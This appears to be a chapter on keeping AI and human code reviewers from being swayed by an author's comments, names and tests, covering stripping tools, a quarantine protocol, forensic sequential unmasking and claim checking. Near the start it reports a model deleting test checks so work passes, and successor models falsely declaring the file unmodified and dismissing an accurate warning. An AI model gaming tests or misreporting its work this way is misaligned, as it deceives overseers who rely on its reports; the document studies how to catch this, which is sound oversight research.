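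In a pilot task excluded from the scores, an earlier model had removed 11 of a file's 15 checks, including one with a wrong expected answer. The original file was no longer available. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 each took over the task and declared the test file unmodified. All three also dismissed an accurate earlier message about the faulty check as mistaken, because they could no longer find that check in the file. Deleting a test is harder to detect than loosening it, because no suspicious code remains in the file.

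Across many runs, Wu and colleagues also found that five leading models passed 97 percent of the tasks when they started the work themselves, but 81 percent when they took over from the weaker model. They failed 56 of 165 coding takeovers, and in 44 of those failures the final code still contained the cheat. In a small follow-up, an edited test file survived in 17 of 18 runs under the ordinary conditions, but in only 1 of 18 when the researchers showed the new model exactly what had changed. The same information had much less effect on cheats in the program itself, which survived in 16 of 24 runs with it and 22 of 24 without it.

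These models were continuing a session, and in at least some tasks nothing told them that a different model had written the earlier messages. A separate reviewer might be more suspicious because it would have no earlier approval to defend, but the benchmark did not compare the two. Each model's results also varied across tasks. In another takeover, Opus 5.5 restored a test file that the previous model had edited, and GPT-6 Astra left the edit in place.

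### Programmers who judge generated assertions

If models overlook faulty tests, a human could read the tests as a second safeguard. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports how well people did a similar task. In the study, 86 programmers saw a function, its docstring and one assertion, and judged whether the assertion described the function correctly. The assertions were postconditions, which are checks that a function's result must satisfy for any valid input. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written a correct and an incorrect one for each of 26 short Python functions.

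They recognised 73.9 percent of the correct assertions as correct, but only 49.0 percent of the incorrect ones as incorrect. They were about equally confident in both cases, at around 4 on a scale from 0 to 5. The threshold calculation used for model reviewers gives a d′ of about 0.6 and a criterion of about −0.3, which means that they discriminated weakly between correct and incorrect assertions and tended to accept them. This calculation is not in the paper.

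The largest difference came from a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, without repeats. The incorrect assertion looked plausible but failed when the first list contained the same element twice. Ninety-two percent of participants recognised the correct assertion, and 10 percent recognised the incorrect one as wrong. Like the shipping fault, the error shows up only for certain inputs, so a reader has to think of such an input to notice it.

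Some assertions came with a comment describing what they checked, but even accurate comments did not improve the programmers' judgement. Programmers who saw a comment that left out part of what the assertion checked were less accurate than those who saw an exact comment, and more confident than those who saw no comment. More experienced programmers were no more accurate than others.

Kaufman and colleagues told participants to assume that the code was correct, so a wrong assertion contradicted the code in front of them. In the shipping example, the wrong bundled test agrees with the code and contradicts only the specification, which could make the error harder to find. The study also used assertions from older models, whose mistakes may be easier or harder to see than those of current models.

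Careful checking seems to have helped. Participants spent an average of 123 seconds on the incorrect assertions they caught and 97 seconds on those they accepted. In a follow-up, ten more programmers explained their reasoning aloud. When they judged an assertion wrong, they had usually worked through a concrete input that broke it, but mostly to confirm a suspicion they already had. A reader who doesn't suspect a problem with an order of exactly 100 may never try that input.

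## Removing comments, names and tests before review

Stripping removes the author's framing from the whole artifact before review so that it can't sway the reviewer. The reviewer reads a copy of the code that behaves the same way but contains little of the author's wording. The reviewer still needs the specification, because the stripped copy gives few clues about what the code is for.

### A stripping procedure

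To study whether models recognise their own code, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, built a tool that removes the usual marks of style from Python programs. It deletes comments, docstrings and type annotations, replaces local names with neutral ones, and prints the program in a standard format. The following procedure adapts the tool to code review.

1. Parse the code. A parser turns the file into a syntax tree, which represents the program's structure. Searching for the `#` that starts a Python comment is less reliable, because the same character can appear inside a string.
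2. Delete comments and docstrings, except for comments that give instructions to a compiler or another tool. If a function contains only a docstring, put the empty statement `pass` in its place, or the file will no longer run.
3. Rename local variables to `v0`, `v1` and so on, skipping any name already in use. Keep every name that other code may rely on, including functions, classes and attributes. Parameters belong in this group too, because a Python caller can write `shipping_cost(total=100)`.
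4. Set aside the tests that the author wrote. If the author edited an existing test, restore the earlier version.
5. Confirm that the program is unchanged. Undo the renaming in the new syntax tree, delete the docstrings from the original tree, and check that the two trees match. Then run the same tests on both copies and compare the results.
6. Record what the tool removed or renamed, with line numbers, so that a programmer can trace the reviewer's findings back to the original file.

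The author's tests are useful in step 5 even if they expect the wrong answers, because the comparison only checks whether both copies give the same result. A test that wrongly expects 5 for an order of exactly 100 can still help with that.

Barkhordar and Thapa checked their tool on solutions to the short Python problems in MBPP by running the tests before and after stripping. With the final version, every solution by their five main models got the same result both times. An earlier version failed to rename nested functions and the parameters of lambdas (short unnamed functions), and the next broke imports inside functions. After each fix, the researchers repeated the judgments whose code had changed, 309 of 4,111 the first time and 58 of 5,396 the second. Running the tests can expose a broken import, but not a name the tool missed, because a leftover name doesn't affect the results. A stripping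 tool therefore also needs to search for leftover names.

### The shipping function after stripping

For the shipping function, the reviewer receives the specification and this copy:

```python
def shipping_cost(total):
    v0 = total > 100
    return 0 if v0 else 5
```

The record of changes stays outside the reviewer's view:

| Material | In the author's file | In the reviewer's copy |
|---|---|---|
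| Docstring | "Return the shipping cost: free for orders above 100, otherwise 5." | Deleted |
| Comment | "Checked the boundary at 100." | Deleted |
| Local name | `qualifies_for_free_shipping` | `v0` |
| Bundled test | `test_order_of_exactly_100`, which expects 5 | Set aside |

The specification is now the only statement of the rule in English. The reviewer can't check the code against the docstring by mistake, and no variable name suggests the comparison is right. It may still overlook the difference between `>` and "100 or more".

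The instructions should tell the reviewer that a tool has removed the comments and tests and replaced some names. Otherwise the reviewer may report the missing documentation or unhelpful names such as `v0` as the author's faults.

Stripping helps even more in the version of the example where the author loosened an existing test. Step 4 restores the project's original test, which expects 0 for an order of 100. The author's code fails that test, which exposes the fault before the reviewer reads the code. The tool needs the project's change history to restore the test, since the edited file doesn't show what the test used to require.

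The material the tool removed also needs attention after the review. Suppose the reviewer finds the fault and a programmer changes `>` to `>=`. The docstring still reads "above 100", and the author's test now fails because it checks for 5. The reviewer can't point out either problem because it wasn't shown the docstring or the test.

### Comments and docstrings with a function

Some comments affect how a program is built. In the programming language Go, a line starting with `//go:build` sets the conditions for including a file in the program, as Go Wiki's *Comments* explains. A project might define the same function in one file for Linux and in another for Windows. If a tool deletes these lines, Go may include both files and fail to build the program because the function is defined twice.

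A Go comment can contain code. When cgo, Go's tool for calling C code, compiles the C parts of a program, it uses the text of the comment directly above the line `import "C"` (Go, 2009). Deleting that comment can remove functions that the rest of the file calls.

Other comments control checking tools. In Python, `# type: ignore` suppresses a type checker's complaint about a line, and `# nosec` makes the security scanner Bandit skip one. The program runs the same without these comments, but a reviewer should still see them because they record that the author switched off a check. This applies even to `# nosec`, which also conveys the author's opinion that the line is safe.

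Docstrings can affect how a program runs. Python exposes a docstring to the program as `__doc__`, and some command-line tools print it as their help text. A docstring can also contain examples that Python's `doctest` module runs as tests. If the shipping docstring included the call `shipping_cost(100)` with the expected result 5, that example would be a bundled test, and the stripping tool should set it aside with the other tests.

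Renaming can break a program that uses reflection, which means looking up its own parts by name while it runs. For example, a program might join "shipping_" to a country's name and call the function with that name. Step 3 keeps function names, so this call would still work. But a Python program can also look up local variables by name with `locals()`. A log message that printed `qualifies_for_free_shipping` this way would fail once the variable had been renamed `v0`. Comparing syntax trees would not detect the failure, because undoing the renaming restores the original tree. Running both copies would reveal it if a test reached the log message. The simplest precaution is to keep the local names in any function that uses `locals()`.

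If the reviewer only reads the stripped copy, a small error introduced by the stripping tool may do no harm. But a reviewer that runs the code, like those in Cuadron and Gupta's benchmark, could report that error as the author's.

Stripping documentation is wrong when it is part of the work under review. If a user asked for docstrings throughout a library, a reviewer that receives none can't judge the result. The shipping docstring is also itself a fault if other programmers rely on it. A reviewer assessing documentation therefore has to see it at some point, perhaps separately from judging the code.

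### Framing that survives

The author's views and habits can still reach the reviewer through what remains:

- Error messages and other strings, which Barkhordar and Thapa's tool keeps. "Free shipping requires more than 100" would survive.
- Public names. A function called `validated_total` suggests that something has checked the total.
- Types. Barkhordar and Thapa deleted type annotations, but some Python programs read them while running, and in languages such as Java and Go types are part of the program. A type called `SafeHtml` makes a claim about every value that has it.
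- Structure and length. The stripped copy keeps the order of steps, the number of functions and any special cases that the author chose to handle.

Deleting comments and renaming local variables would also leave in place the uncalled functions that Moon and colleagues added to make programs look more complex. A tool could search for uncalled functions and remove them, but in a large project, code in another file might call a function that appears unused or look it up by name.

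Barkhordar and Thapa measured how much of an author's style remained after stripping. They trained a simple text classifier to match two solutions to the two models that wrote them. Before stripping, it matched 74 to 100 percent of the pairs correctly, depending on the models. After stripping, it still matched 93 to 96 percent of the pairs that included a GPT-5 solution and 58 to 83 percent of the others. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

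The tested models mostly failed to use these remaining signs when asked who wrote which code, but length was an exception. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had to tell its own stripped solution from one by GPT-5, it chose the longer program 64.5 percent of the time, although its own was longer in only 16 percent of the pairs. Code length may therefore still influence a reviewer after stripping.

### Thornton's test of comment stripping

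To keep reassuring comments from influencing security reviews, Thornton tested a tool that removed all comments before the model searched the program for weaknesses. The table compares the resulting detection rates with those for code with its reassuring comments left in.

| Reviewer | Comments left in | Comments stripped | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.0% | 96.9% | +2.9 |
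| GPT-5.2 | 91.9% | 95.9% | +4.0 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 93.0% | 89.0% | −4.0 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 92.0% | 91.0% | −1.0 |
| Overall | 92.5% | 93.2% | +0.7 |

Thornton advises against stripping, arguing that the lost information outweighs the protection. This conclusion is surprising because two of the four models in this table improved and the overall rate rose slightly.

The two columns probably don't cover the same mix of programs, though. The left-hand column uses only one type of comment, on up to 100 programs. For the other column, Thornton reports 4,646 runs without errors across four remedies and four models, or about 290 per combination. The study had 100 programs with each simple type of comment and 30 with each of three elaborate types, so two simple types and all three elaborate ones would make 290. The percentages fit as well, since 281 detections in 290 runs give 96.9 percent,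 a rate that 100 runs can't produce.

The paper doesn't state this mix explicitly, so it is an inference. If it is right, each of the first 30 programs is counted five times in the stripped runs and each of the other 70 only twice. Most of the models found the weaknesses in those 30 programs more easily even without comments, so the extra weight on them would raise the stripped results whether or not stripping helped.

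The size of this advantage can be estimated, because removing the comments should turn every version of a program into the same bare code. Claude Opus 4.6 found 95 percent of the weaknesses in all 100 bare programs and every weakness in the easier 30. With the inferred mix, its expected rate is

(2 × 95 + 3 × 30) / 290 = 96.6 percent.

The published rate of 96.9 percent is almost the same. The easier mix would account for about 1.6 points of the apparent 2.9-point gain, and the small difference between commented and bare code in the main experiment would account for about 1.0. The same calculation gives 95.2 percent for GPT-5.2, close to the published 95.9. Neither calculation is in the paper.

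For the other two models, the results after stripping were worse than expected. The mix predicts 91.4 percent for DeepSeek Chat and 95.2 percent for Sonar Pro, but the published rates are 89.0 and 91.0 percent. These gaps are hard to attribute to stripping, because the prediction already assumes code without comments. Variation between runs could explain them, or the tool may have produced something slightly different from the bare programs. Sonar Pro's expected rate is also less certain because many of its earlier runs failed.

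The paper also reports that stripping recovered 17 of 57 weaknesses the models had missed with the comments in place. But the rates in the left-hand column imply fewer than 30 misses among these four models, so it isn't clear where the 57 comes from. In any case, a recovery rate doesn't count the weaknesses a model found with the comments but missed without them.

Thornton's main experiment is a better test of stripping, since its bare programs are what a perfect stripping tool would produce. It showed no net effect across the eight models. The main support for the advice against stripping is DeepSeek Chat's loss, but in this experiment that loss was a net four programs out of 100, which could easily be chance.

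It is also unclear what useful information DeepSeek Chat could have lost, because the comments falsely said that the dangerous code was safe. Some comments named the weakness in order to deny it, which might have drawn the model's attention to the problem or inflated the keyword-based score. Neither possibility is strong evidence about the effect of removing ordinary comments. The benchmark contained no safe programs, so the effect of stripping on false alarms is also unknown.

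### Bias removed by stripping

Stripping can prevent some measured biases. In the "correct code" experiment, Moon and colleagues had already deleted the original comments, so removing the comment they added would exactly restore the version without it. The reviewer would become stricter without getting better at telling correct code from incorrect code, but the code's author could no longer influence how strict it was.

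Removing false descriptions would bring a clearer benefit, because they also made the reviewers worse at telling correct programs from faulty ones. In both cases, the researchers had added every comment in the experiment, so removing them would bring these gains without losing a useful comment.

Barkhordar and Thapa found that telling models to ignore comments, docstrings and formatting unless these affected correctness did not prevent bias when the models chose the better of two solutions. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose its own solution over DeepSeek-V3's 75.2 percent of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, judging the same pairs, chose Haiku's 63.4 percent of the time. After stripping, Haiku chose its own solution 47.8 percent of the time and Gemini chose Haiku's 48.9 percent of the time.

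Much of Haiku's preference seems to have been for documentation. When only one solution had a docstring, Haiku chose it 84 percent of the time, and it also favoured documented code when neither solution was its own. Stripping made the two models' solutions identical for 72 of the 257 problems, and the researchers left those pairs out of the second comparison. The experiment measured preferences, so it doesn't establish that the judges chose correct solutions more often after stripping.

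The author's prose outside the source file can also be withheld. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) found that withholding the submitter's prose from two automated review tools restored detection of security flaws in most affected cases.

### Intent lost by stripping

The strongest evidence for keeping comments comes from *LLMs as Validators for Cross-Chain Bridges* (Rahman, Samiha and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built a Solana bridge, which is software that lets people move assets between blockchains, then made four faulty versions that each lacked a security check. Six configurations of five open-weight models reviewed each version 100 times with the original comments and 100 times without them. A diagnosis counted as correct only if it identified the planted flaw and the function containing it.

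The models correctly diagnosed 24 percent of the faulty inputs without comments and 60 percent with them. Llama 3.3 70B improved from 1 correct diagnosis in 400 runs to 188. Without comments, five of the six configurations flagged the secure version in at least 93 percent of reviews, so they could barely tell it from the faulty ones.

Most of the improvement came in versions whose comments revealed the flaw. In two faulty versions, comments in the affected function described the missing check. With those comments, every configuration diagnosed one of these flaws in at least 99 of 100 runs and the other in at least 71. In another version, the code compared an administrator's public key with the stored one but never checked that the administrator had signed the request. No comment mentioned the missing signature check, and comments elsewhere in the program didn't help; correct diagnoses fell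 from 30 to 20 in 600 runs.

Reviewers can rarely expect such useful comments, because an author who knew that a check was missing would normally add it. A comment is more likely to state a requirement, such as "the administrator must sign this request", above code that fails to enforce it. Deleting that comment would remove a good clue, unless the specification contained the same requirement.

*On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) found that comments can also help models repair code. A version of DeepSeek-Coder trained without comments reproduced the known fix exactly for 5.57 percent of bugs in code without comments and 7.90 percent in code with them. For a version trained with comments, the rates were 5.09 and 12.77 percent. Fixing a known bug is a different task from deciding whether code is correct, so these gains may not carry over to review.

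*When Names Disappear* (2025) reports that neutral names can lower a model's accuracy when it predicts what code does. Barkhordar and Thapa add that code full of generic names may look unlike anything a model would normally write. A reviewer might therefore respond to how unusual the stripped program looks as well as to the missing claims. Deleting comments while keeping the original names avoids this problem, but the reviewer then still sees any misleading names, such as `qualifies_for_free_shipping`.

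Another version of the shipping function illustrates the loss of intent. Suppose that the shop receives its totals in cents:

```python
def shipping_cost(total):
    # The basket service reports totals in cents.
    return 0 if total >= 10_000 else 500
```

This function is correct if the comment is true. A reviewer that sees only the code and the specification finds 10,000 where it expects 100, and 500 where it expects 5. It might guess that the amounts are in cents, or it might raise a false alarm. The comment provides the information the reviewer needs, but the reviewer can't confirm it from this file. With the comment, the reviewer would probably accept the function even if the service actually reported euros, in which case nobody with an order under 10,000 euros would get free shipping.

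*Words Speak Louder Than Code* raises the same difficulty with the text that accompanies a proposed change. A change's description may explain its purpose and assumptions, which the code alone doesn't reveal. The paper tested instructions to ignore the accompanying text but did not test removing it. For future work, it suggests removing the description when the reviewer judges security and keeping it when the reviewer judges whether the code does what the author intended. For the shipping function, keeping the description when judging intent would encourage the reviewer to check the code against the author's misreading.

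Whether stripping is worthwhile depends mainly on whether the reviewer has a complete specification. If it does, it doesn't need the author's account of what the code should do, and deleting a comment such as "Checked the boundary at 100" removes nothing useful. If it has only the author's description, stripping removes the only statement of what the code should do. The reviewer could then look for crashes and familiar security flaws, but it would have no basis for choosing between `>` and `>=`.

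Real specifications usually fall between these extremes. They state the main rule but omit details such as the units another service uses. Deleting claims of correctness is therefore easier to justify than deleting every comment. But a tool can't always separate these claims from useful details, because one sentence may contain both, as in "Checked with the basket team: totals are in cents." Keeping the removed text at least allows it to be consulted later, for example after the reviewer's first verdict.

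## Showing the author's material only after a first verdict

Like stripping, quarantine uses a tool to remove the author's comments and tests from the file, but the reviewer gets to read them after it has judged the code. They can't influence the first verdict, but they can still supply a missing detail afterwards, such as the units of a total.

### The protocol

1. A tool strips the code and stores the removed material, with line numbers, where the reviewer can't open it.
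2. The reviewer reads the specification and writes down what the program should return for a few inputs, including those at any boundary.
3. It reads the stripped code, gives a verdict and lists its findings. Each finding names a line, an input, the result that the specification requires and the result that the code gives.
4. A program saves this record so that the reviewer can't rewrite it.
5. The reviewer receives the comments, docstrings, original names and tests, labelled as the author's unverified claims.
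6. It may add findings, including faults in the comments and tests themselves. It may withdraw an earlier finding only by pointing to code, or to the output of a run, that shows the finding was wrong.
7. The final report gives both verdicts and the reason for every change.

The rule on withdrawals is strict because a reassuring comment is harmful when it leads the reviewer to drop objections. If "Checked the boundary at 100" were reason enough to drop a finding, quarantine would only delay the comment's effect. A pass on a bundled test isn't reason enough either, since the author chose the expected answer. The reviewer has to compare the value the code returned with the value the specification requires.

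A reviewer could still drop a finding because of a comment and then cite a line of code as the reason, so a separate check on withdrawals would help. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes Sauron, a system that checks evidence in this way when it grades the work of AI agents. One model investigates and makes claims, each with a pointer to its source. If a claim needs interpretation, a separate model call is given only the claim and the cited passage. A verdict stands only if verified claims support it.

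Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 637 pairs of agent runs, one faulty and one clean in each pair. It detected 97 percent of the planted faults and raised false alarms on 2 percent of the clean runs. Because the tasks were personal errands, such as auditing subscriptions, and the figures describe the whole system, they don't show what a separate check would add to code review.

Nobody appears to have tested the full quarantine protocol on code. The case for it rests on experience in forensic science and on experiments on some of its parts.

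### The shipping function in quarantine

The reviewer works out from the specification that shipping should cost 5 for an order of 99 and nothing for orders of 100 and 101. It then reads the stripped function, in which `v0 = total > 100`, and finds that it would charge 5 for shipping on an order of 100. It records one finding (input 100, required result 0, actual result 5) and rejects the function.

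The author's material then arrives, with these consequences:

| Author's claim | Effect on the recorded finding | New finding |
|---|---|---|
| Comment: "Checked the boundary at 100." | None, because it cites no code or output | None |
| Docstring: free "above 100" | None, because it only repeats what the code does | The docstring contradicts the specification |
| Name: `qualifies_for_free_shipping` | None | The name is wrong for an order of 100 |
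| Test: expects 5 at 100 | Confirms that the code returns 5 | The test expects the wrong answer |

The programmer now knows to correct the docstring and the test along with the comparison.

Suppose instead that the reviewer overlooks the boundary and accepts the function. The test's name then points the reviewer to an order of exactly 100, and the expected answer of 5 contradicts the result the reviewer wrote down from the specification. This gives the reviewer a second chance to find the fault, which it would not have if the author's material were permanently stripped.

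The version of the function that works in cents is harder to judge. The reviewer objects to the threshold of 10,000, then reads the comment that the basket service reports totals in cents. It shouldn't withdraw the finding based on the comment alone, but it can check the comment by opening the basket service's code or requesting a sample total. If it can do neither, it should keep the finding as a question for someone who knows the service. That may waste a person's time on correct code, but it also catches a wrong comment.

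### Sequential unmasking in forensic science

In *Sequential Unmasking*, Krane, Ford and colleagues (2008) proposed a similar protocol for DNA evidence, in which the analyst interprets the crime-scene sample before seeing any profile for comparison. DNA from a crime scene is often degraded or mixed, so the analyst has to decide which genetic variants, or alleles, are present. An analyst who already knows a suspect's profile may interpret doubtful alleles as matching it.

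The analyst first records the alleles, the probable number of contributors, the chance that the test missed something, and which alleles would include or exclude a person as a contributor. Next, the analyst sees the profile of anyone whose DNA should be there, such as the victim, and calculates how common the remaining profile is in the population. The analyst sees the suspects' profiles only after that. A separate case manager handles the rest of the case information. In the quarantine protocol, the stripping tool replaces the case manager, and the results written down from the specification serve the same purpose as the list of alleles.

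The 2008 protocol let analysts revise their first interpretation freely as long as they documented the changes. Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, objected that documenting a change makes possible bias visible but doesn't prevent it. Their version, linear sequential unmasking, limits revisions. Among other limits, they suggest capping the number of changes or letting analysts add to the first analysis but not delete from it. Analysts could also record their confidence at the start, and the rules could then forbid changes to a confident judgement or require a blind review by another examiner.

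Quarantine's rule is stricter than letting the reviewer revise its findings freely, but less strict than banning it from deleting any. A complete ban would be too severe for code, because running the code can prove a finding wrong. Confidence ratings would be easy to add, and withdrawing a confident finding could then require agreement from a reviewer that had not seen the comments.

Dror and colleagues also separate irrelevant information, which a case manager can withhold, from information that can bias the analyst but is needed for the task. Comments contain both kinds. A reviewer never needs a comment like "correct code", but it may need one like "totals are in cents". Some biasing information can't be removed, such as the meaning of the words in a handwriting sample. The public names and error messages that remain after stripping pose the same problem.

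Dror and Kukucka (2021) point out in *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)* that the same information can lead people to different decisions when they receive it in a different order. *Biased and Biasing*, a review of bias in forensic work, recommends starting with the most relevant, most objective and least biasing material. Applied to quarantine, this order would put factual notes about units or other systems before the author's opinions of the code.

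The same review reports that the FBI Laboratory put more emphasis on a linear approach after it wrongly matched a fingerprint to a man named Mayfield. An official inquiry had found that circular reasoning played a role in the error.

There is less evidence that sequential unmasking works than its reputation suggests. In a published reply to Krane and colleagues, Jeffrey Wells agreed with the principle but noted that nobody knew how often the bias occurred in DNA work, or would know whether the new procedure had helped. Brent Ostrum then read the studies that Krane and colleagues had cited in their defence. Several tested students instead of working examiners, and those with fingerprint experts had only five or six participants.

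Evidence of the bias has grown since then. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a systematic review that found an influence of confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. But evidence that context sways examiners does not establish that a particular order of work protects them. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) provides a worksheet for applying the expanded method to real cases. When the research centre CSAFE announced the worksheet, Quigley-McBride was still looking for laboratories to take part in the first tests of its effectiveness.

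### Visible comments and human code reviewers

An experiment with human code reviewers gives a reason to show comments at some point. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) asked 85 developers to review one of two short Java changes. Each change contained three bugs, two of the same type. Some developers saw a comment from an earlier reviewer pointing out one of those two. The researchers checked which developers found the other two bugs.

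In one change, the comment concerned a method that would crash if passed `null`, Java's marker for a missing value. Reviewers rarely check for this because they expect the calling code to prevent it. In the other, the comment concerned an ordinary corner case, in which the code returned a wrong value for an unusual input.

| Remaining bug | Found with the comment visible | Found without it |
|---|---|---|
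| Unchecked parameter, same type as the comment | 13 of 21 | 2 of 17 |
| Wrong return value in the same change | 14 of 21 | 14 of 17 |
| Corner case, same type as the comment | 10 of 22 | 8 of 25 |
| Missing value in the same change | 13 of 22 | 16 of 25 |

Only the difference for the unchecked parameter is statistically significant. The comment reminded developers of a problem that they would otherwise have ignored. Spadini and colleagues also expected it to distract them from other bugs, but found no significant evidence that it did. The groups were small, though, and in both changes a slightly lower share of developers found the unrelated bug when a comment was visible.

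The comments in this experiment were accurate bug reports from another reviewer, so the result can't show how an author's reassurance affects people. It suggests that a comment naming a specific concern is worth reading. Spadini and colleagues conclude that their data give no reason to hide one reviewer's comments from another. Withholding comments until after the first verdict would preserve most of the benefit, because a reminder can still lead to a new finding then.

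The developers' explanations for the bugs they missed support holding back the author's tests. The changes came with test code on the same page. Some developers said they had assumed the tests covered all the corner cases, and others said the tests had led them to forget a corner case.

### Reviewing with and without comments

In the security study, Thornton tested a simpler arrangement in which each model reviewed a program once with its comments and once without them. A weakness counted as found if either review found it. No model saw its earlier findings or had to defend them, so the study tests the value of reviewing both versions, but not quarantine's order or its rule on withdrawals.

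The four models detected 96.1 percent of the weaknesses this way and recovered 20 of the 57 that Thornton counts as missed earlier. As with stripping, the count of 57 doesn't match the published detection rates.

The 92.5 percent from the main experiment is a poor baseline because the tests of remedies apparently used an easier mix of programs. The test of another remedy, a tool that warned the reviewer about suspicious comments, also suggests this, since detection was 95.1 percent even though the warnings recovered none of the 57 misses. The stripping arm, at 93.2 percent, is a fairer comparison. Against it, the second review gained about 3 points, mostly from DeepSeek Chat and Sonar Pro.

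Even this gain might have nothing to do with comments. A second review gives a model another chance to notice what it missed, and Thornton did not measure that effect by having the models review identical code twice. The main experiment shows how large the effect of combining two reviews can be. The last column below is calculated from Thornton's published counts and is not in the paper. It covers the five models with results for all 100 programs.

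| Reviewer | Found in bare code | Found with reassuring comments | Found in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95 | 94 | 95 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89 | 93 | 94 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72 | 71 | 83 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70 | 72 | 82 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53 | 58 | 70 |

Llama did about equally well on both versions of the code, but its two reviews together found 11 more weaknesses than the better one alone. Either the comments led it to different weaknesses, or its answers vary from run to run. Thornton believes the models' answers would hardly vary at the study's low randomness setting, in which case the change in comments produced the gain. Otherwise, two reviews of the bare code would have done just as well. Having Llama review the bare code twice would settle the question.

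The cost of keeping every finding is also missing from the results, because the benchmark had no safe programs on which to raise a false alarm. Suppose that one review wrongly rejects 20 percent of correct programs. If a second review makes its errors independently, the share of correct programs that at least one review rejects is

1 − (1 − 0.20)² = 0.36, or 36 percent.

Detection rises by the same rule. If one review catches 70 percent of faulty programs, two independent reviews catch 91 percent. In a batch of 800 correct and 200 faulty programs, the second review would catch 42 more faulty programs and wrongly reject 128 more correct ones. In practice, reviews by the same model tend to repeat each other's errors, which reduces both numbers. If the errors were identical, the second review would add cost without changing any verdicts.

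Quarantine need not produce false alarms at this rate, because the reviewer can withdraw a finding that running the code disproves. But reading the comments can also create new false alarms. In Moon and colleagues' study, a false description led one reviewer to report wrongly that a program ignored ship departures. Any finding about the code that the reviewer adds after reading the comments should therefore name a line and an input, as findings in the first review do.

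### Telling the reviewer to distrust comments

A warning in the prompt takes much less compute than a second review. Thornton instructed models to treat all comments and docstrings as "UNTRUSTED" and to base their analysis on the executable code alone. With this warning, the five commercial models missed 4 weaknesses in commented code that they had found in bare code, down from 14.

An instruction that prescribed a method did less well, leaving 10 such misses. The models had to list where data enters the program, list where it is used and trace the path between them. Thornton suggests that this fixed procedure made the models less likely to detect problems it did not cover, such as errors that depend on timing.

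The fall from 14 to 4 is encouraging, but it covers only losses. Under the ordinary prompt, gains nearly cancelled the losses, and Thornton gives no matching count of gains under the warning. The warning may also have made the models more likely to report a weakness in any program. Without safe programs in the test, that would look like better resistance to comments.

Such instructions have worked less well in other studies. Barkhordar and Thapa's judges still favoured documented code even when told to ignore documentation. The models in Lam and colleagues' experiment benefited much more from such an instruction when they also reasoned step by step.

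The wording of a prompt can also make a reviewer much too strict. In the experiment Jin and Chen published in March 2026, reviewers rejected correct programs more often when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a repair.

That prompt asked for the verdict first, and for an explanation and a repair only if the answer was no, so writing them can't have caused the rejection. The request alone changed the verdict, perhaps because it implied that something needed repair.

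Quarantine carries the same risk, since the reviewer has to produce a list of findings. The instructions should make clear that an empty list is acceptable. Requiring an input and two results for each finding also makes false alarms easier to expose. If a reviewer claims that the repaired shipping function fails at 100, someone can run `shipping_cost(100)` and get 0, as the specification requires, which is a valid reason to withdraw the finding. Jin and Chen propose a related safeguard, testing both the original program and the model's suggested repair before anyone accepts the rejection.

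### Keeping reviewers from seeing each other's conclusions

Under quarantine, the author's material could go to the same reviewer after its first verdict or to a new one. A new reviewer would have no earlier verdict to defend, but would need to know what the first one found. A small pilot in Song's *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) is relevant to how much information the two reviewers should share.

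The pilot examined whether Claude Opus 4.6 had memorised answers to the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The model attempted nine of the benchmark's problems five times each, in separate sessions. Three analysts each examined a group of three problems and saw the raw results but not one another's conclusions. A fourth participant combined their reports.

Song's evidence for this separation is one problem from the astronomy library Astropy. One analyst attributed the problem's odd results to a faulty test. Another, who cross-checked the data without seeing that explanation, also found signs of memorisation. Song argues that an analyst working alone would probably have settled on the first explanation, but the pilot didn't include one for comparison. The pilot covered only 45 attempts by one model and produced one such case, so it illustrates the idea but doesn't establish that it works.

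Song also tried the opposite arrangement, in which each stage received the previous stage's conclusions. A reviewer produced 15 findings on three of the artifacts from the earlier review experiments. A verifier that was given the findings and the reasoning behind them confirmed all 15. A third stage then accepted them all, and the F1 score stayed at 32.9 percent. Each artifact had five planted errors, so that score means only about five of the findings matched one. The verifier also confirmed the other ten, though some of those may have been real defects.

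If that behaviour is typical, a reviewer in quarantine may keep its first findings just because it has already recorded them. This would stop a reassuring comment from overturning a correct finding, but it would also preserve false alarms. A fresh session could test each finding by running the input given in it and comparing the result with the specification, without reading the first reviewer's argument.

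## Checking the author's claims instead of hiding them

A reviewer can test the author's claims the same way as another reviewer's findings, by running an input and comparing the result with the specification. Stripping and quarantine control whether and when the reviewer reads the author's words. With claim checking, the reviewer can read them from the start but gives a claim no weight until a check supports it. Even a wrong claim can help the reviewer choose what to test. The comment "Checked the boundary at 100" is weak evidence that the shipping function handles 100 correctly, but it identifies 100 as an input worth trying.

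### Sorting the claims

Running the code settles a claim about what it does with a given input, such as "free for orders above 100". A claim about every possible run is harder to settle this way, because a fault may appear only on a rare path. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, works better for these claims. Some claims, such as "correct code", can't be checked at all.

| Author's claim | How to settle it |
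|---|---|
| "Free for orders above 100" | Run the function at 99, 100 and 101 |
| "The basket service reports totals in cents" | Request a sample total from the service |
| "The caller must hold the lock" | Trace every call with static analysis |
| "User input cannot alter this database query" | Trace the input to the query with static analysis |
| "Checked the boundary at 100" | Ignore the claim that someone checked, but run the function at 100 |
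| "Correct code" or "written by an expert" | No check exists, so give it no weight |

Giving a claim no weight also means not holding it against the code. Moon and colleagues found that model reviewers rejected correct programs more often when comments said a beginner wrote them. That is as much a mistake as trusting a program because a comment says an expert wrote it.

A claim about behaviour needs to be checked against both the code and the specification. The shipping docstring matches the code but not the specification, so a checker that only ran the function would mark the docstring as verified.

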